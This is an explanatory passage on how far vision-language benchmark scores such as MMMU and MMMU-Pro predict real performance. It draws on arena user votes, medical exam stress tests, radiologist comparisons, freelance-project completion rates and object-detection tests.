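The features include reply length and formatting. Length had the largest weight, 0.27 overall. Its weight was 0.19 for homework questions and 0.46 for image descriptions, perhaps because users have little besides style to judge by when both models describe a picture correctly. InternVL2 and Reka Flash, which wrote unusually long replies, fell in most categories after the correction. The correction can go too far, though, because users sometimes prefer a longer reply for the useful information it adds.

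A ranking also doesn't show how often all the models fail. Users rejected both replies in 31% of homework comparisons and 21% of those that required reading text in the image, compared with 11% for image descriptions.

The votes may reflect language ability as much as vision. LMSYS's first image ranking closely followed its ranking for text-only conversations. This could mean that users reward good writing even when they ask about a picture, or that the same companies lead in both language and vision.

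The way a site collects votes can add more bias. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these votes favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Selective submission can raise a rating even if the voters are unbiased. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a margin of error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest result. The standard error is about 5 points, and the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The published rating would therefore be about 8 points too high, almost as large as the gap between first and second place in March 2026. Discarding the early votes and collecting new ones after release would remove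 this advantage.

The users also do not represent everyone who needs a vision-language model. Chou and colleagues found many science problems, riddles and jokes among the questions, but few questions about medicine or help for people with impaired sight.

### Medical exams and medical work

Medicine offers the most detailed comparisons because it has image exams, qualified people to compare models with, and work that others can check. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice cases from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. When the images were removed, GPT-5's score fell 13.3 points on the NEJM cases but only 3.7 on the JAMA cases. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks also judged the JAMA cases mostly answerable from the text, so a high JAMA score is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

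The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary, and changed them in several ways. For a separate set of 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. The table shows accuracy in percent for an older and a newer model. Guessing would give 20%.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 175 questions, unchanged | 46.3 | 66.3 |
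| Image removed | 3.4 | 37.7 |
| Options reordered | 46.9 | 70.9 |
| Wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 84.0 | 90.9 |
| Wrong options replaced and image removed | 2.3 | 20.0 |
| 40 questions, unchanged | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| Image replaced, different option correct | 41.7 | 51.7 |

GPT-4o scored 2% to 3% without the image because it often refused to answer, which Gu and colleagues suggest may be the more appropriate behavior in medicine. GPT-5 did answer and scored well above chance, but its score fell exactly to chance when the original wrong options were also removed. It had evidently been using the set of options. The wrong options may have revealed the right one by resembling it, or GPT-5 may have memorized the list during training.

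Replacing the image lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 31.6 points. A model that only repeated memorized answers would have scored close to zero on the altered questions, so GPT-5 did respond to many of the new images. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how often GPT-5 repeated its original answer.

The same paper's appendix tests predictive validity more directly by scoring the models on writing chest X-ray reports. The report score below measures how closely a draft matches the radiologist's original, and higher is better.

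| | NEJM cases | X-ray report score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 0.628 |
| o3 | 80.9% | 0.596 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 0.648 |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 0.626 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 0.496 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.1. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five multiple-choice benchmarks in the paper but lost to it on all five measures of report quality. MedVERSA, a specialized medical model, had a report score of 1.103, far above any of the six models compared. The comparison is very small, and the automatic measures can penalize a correct report written in an unfamiliar style, but it gives no support for choosing a report-writing model by its multiple-choice score.

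User votes also ranked the models differently from the exam. In October 2025, a chat version of GPT-4o scored 1234 on LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1241, a difference within the margins of error. GPT-4o was 13 points behind on the NEJM cases, though that may have been a different version of the model.

### Comparisons with radiologists

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They collected 50 difficult scans that reverse image search could not find in public datasets, and asked for the single most specific diagnosis. Experts who didn't know whose answers they were grading gave one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct diagnosis.

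Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% accuracy and four trainees 45%. GPT-5, the best model, scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 1%. The researchers chose cases that separate experts from beginners, so these figures don't predict accuracy on an ordinary day's scans. The test also left out the patient's history, which a radiologist would normally have.

The trainees' reported score of 45% is doubtful. The paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which can't average 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is 56%. This affects the main claim of a November 2025 follow-up, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in one run through its web interface and an average of 57% in three runs through its API. If the trainees scored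 56%, the model roughly matched them rather than surpassing them.

The next version of the test, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and lets models answer "I don't know", which scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident right answer earns ten points and a confident wrong answer loses ten, for a maximum score of 2,000.

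Two models with the same accuracy, the measure MMMU uses, can get very different scores under this rule. Suppose both diagnose 60% of the cases correctly with full confidence. If one is confidently wrong on the other 40%, it gets 1,200 − 800 = 400 points. If the other declines to answer 30% and is confidently wrong on only 10%, it gets 1,200 − 200 = 1,000 points.

Radiologists scored 988.7 points on RadLE 2.0, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy among the models, close to that of the radiologists. On four-option MMMU-Pro, Claude Fable 5 instead led Gemini 3 Pro by about 8 points, though different teams tested the two models. Declining to answer may partly explain the reversal, since a model that declines more often makes fewer lucky guesses.

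The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that sells a specialized model, reports a larger gap. No general-purpose model tested passed any of 70 sheets in the format of an older UK radiology exam, or any of 16 sheets of 25 abnormal X-rays each. Pass counts don't show how close the models came, and the report calls its pass mark for the second exam deliberately high. The company has not released the exam questions, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

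The company's page *Domain beats generalist where it counts* describes a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that came closer to clinical use by having radiologists judge finished reports. Radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham compared four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from the company's earlier model and between 16% and 57% of those from the other systems. Such wide differences on one common task are a reason to test a model on that task rather than rely on a general score. Acceptance rates don't measure whether patients got better or faster diagnoses.

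### Paid projects and practical visual tasks

Paid work requires much more than answering questions about a picture. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

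GPT-6 Astra scores 89% on MMMU-Pro but fails almost four out of five of these projects. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. An MMMU question supplies the relevant image, asks for one answer and usually lists the options. A freelance project may take many steps, and one serious mistake can make the result unusable. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time without correcting its errors, it completes the project correctly only 36% of the time (0.95^20), compared with 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

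Many of the possible mistakes don't involve vision. An agent can misunderstand the client's request, leave out a file, export a format the client can't open, or stop before finishing. Other mistakes involve visual skills that MMMU doesn't test. For example, an agent designing a brochure might not notice that its own text runs over a photograph.

MMMU-Pro is also too saturated to show differences as large as those on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra, but even a perfect MMMU-Pro score would be only 11 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The index, however, doesn't show how much of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% came from better vision and how much from better planning, coding or use of software.

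Tests of narrower visual tasks can reveal differences between models with equal MMMU-Pro scores. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, compares the two models on five tasks.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 90.6% | 89% |
| Roboflow, object detection | 61.4% | 82.1% |
| Roboflow, average of five tasks | 74.7% | 83.4% |
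| Roboflow, rank among 63 models | 14 | 2 |

The two MMMU-Pro scores come from different testers, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, but the models are clearly close. On object detection (finding objects and drawing boxes around them), GPT-6 Astra leads by more than 20 points. If the average weights all five tasks equally, its average lead on the other four is about 6 points. For counting parts on a conveyor belt, the detection score is more informative than either model's MMMU-Pro score.

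Operating a computer also requires a model to locate the particular button it has to click in an image, which MMMU's questions rarely test. Chart reading may be closer to what broad benchmarks measure, since *DatBench* found that small models' scores on it closely followed their scores on general image understanding. But both were benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the models would handle a company's own reports well.

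Arena now keeps separate leaderboards for documents and for turning an image into a web page. In June 2026 it added an agent leaderboard based on signs of success in real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting file or have to retry. These signs are less direct than an expert's judgment, but they come from people trying to get something done.

### Where benchmark gains carried over

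Models that improved on benchmarks have often improved elsewhere too. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose by 13 points, and the score on the 50 private radiology cases rose by at least 22. Memorizing MMMU questions could not have produced the gain on the radiology cases.

The medical stress tests gave a similar result. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o under every change that still gave the models an image, including the image replacements that exposed GPT-5's weaknesses. Gu and colleagues accept that newer models are more capable, but call the gains modest.

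Morton, in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, reports that researchers at the University of Tokyo and elsewhere tested eight models on Japan's national exam for radiologists. The best two were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and experts also rated the legitimacy of their answers highly. Both accuracy and these ratings had risen significantly since the researchers' previous report in June 2024. This is weaker evidence than the private radiology cases because the experts judged exam answers, not a model's performance in real work.

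An imprecise benchmark can also help people choose between very different models. To check this, the table compares every pair of the 19 models on the WildVision leaderboard that have MMMU scores, except two pairs with equal scores. It counts how often the model with the higher MMMU score also had the higher user rating.

| Gap on MMMU | Pairs | Users preferred the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 91 | 90 (99%) |
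| Less than 10 points | 78 | 50 (64%) |

When two models' MMMU scores differed by at least 10 points, users almost always preferred the higher-scoring one. The one exception was CogVLM, which users rated slightly above Claude 3 Haiku despite an MMMU score 18 points lower. The pairs are not independent, since each model appears in many of them, and most of the large gaps are between leading models and small open ones. Someone choosing between a leading model and a small open one could still have relied on MMMU scores, without needing to know why one model is better.

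For pairs of models with closer scores, MMMU did only moderately better than chance. This applies to all the leading models of 2026, because their MMMU-Pro scores are so close.
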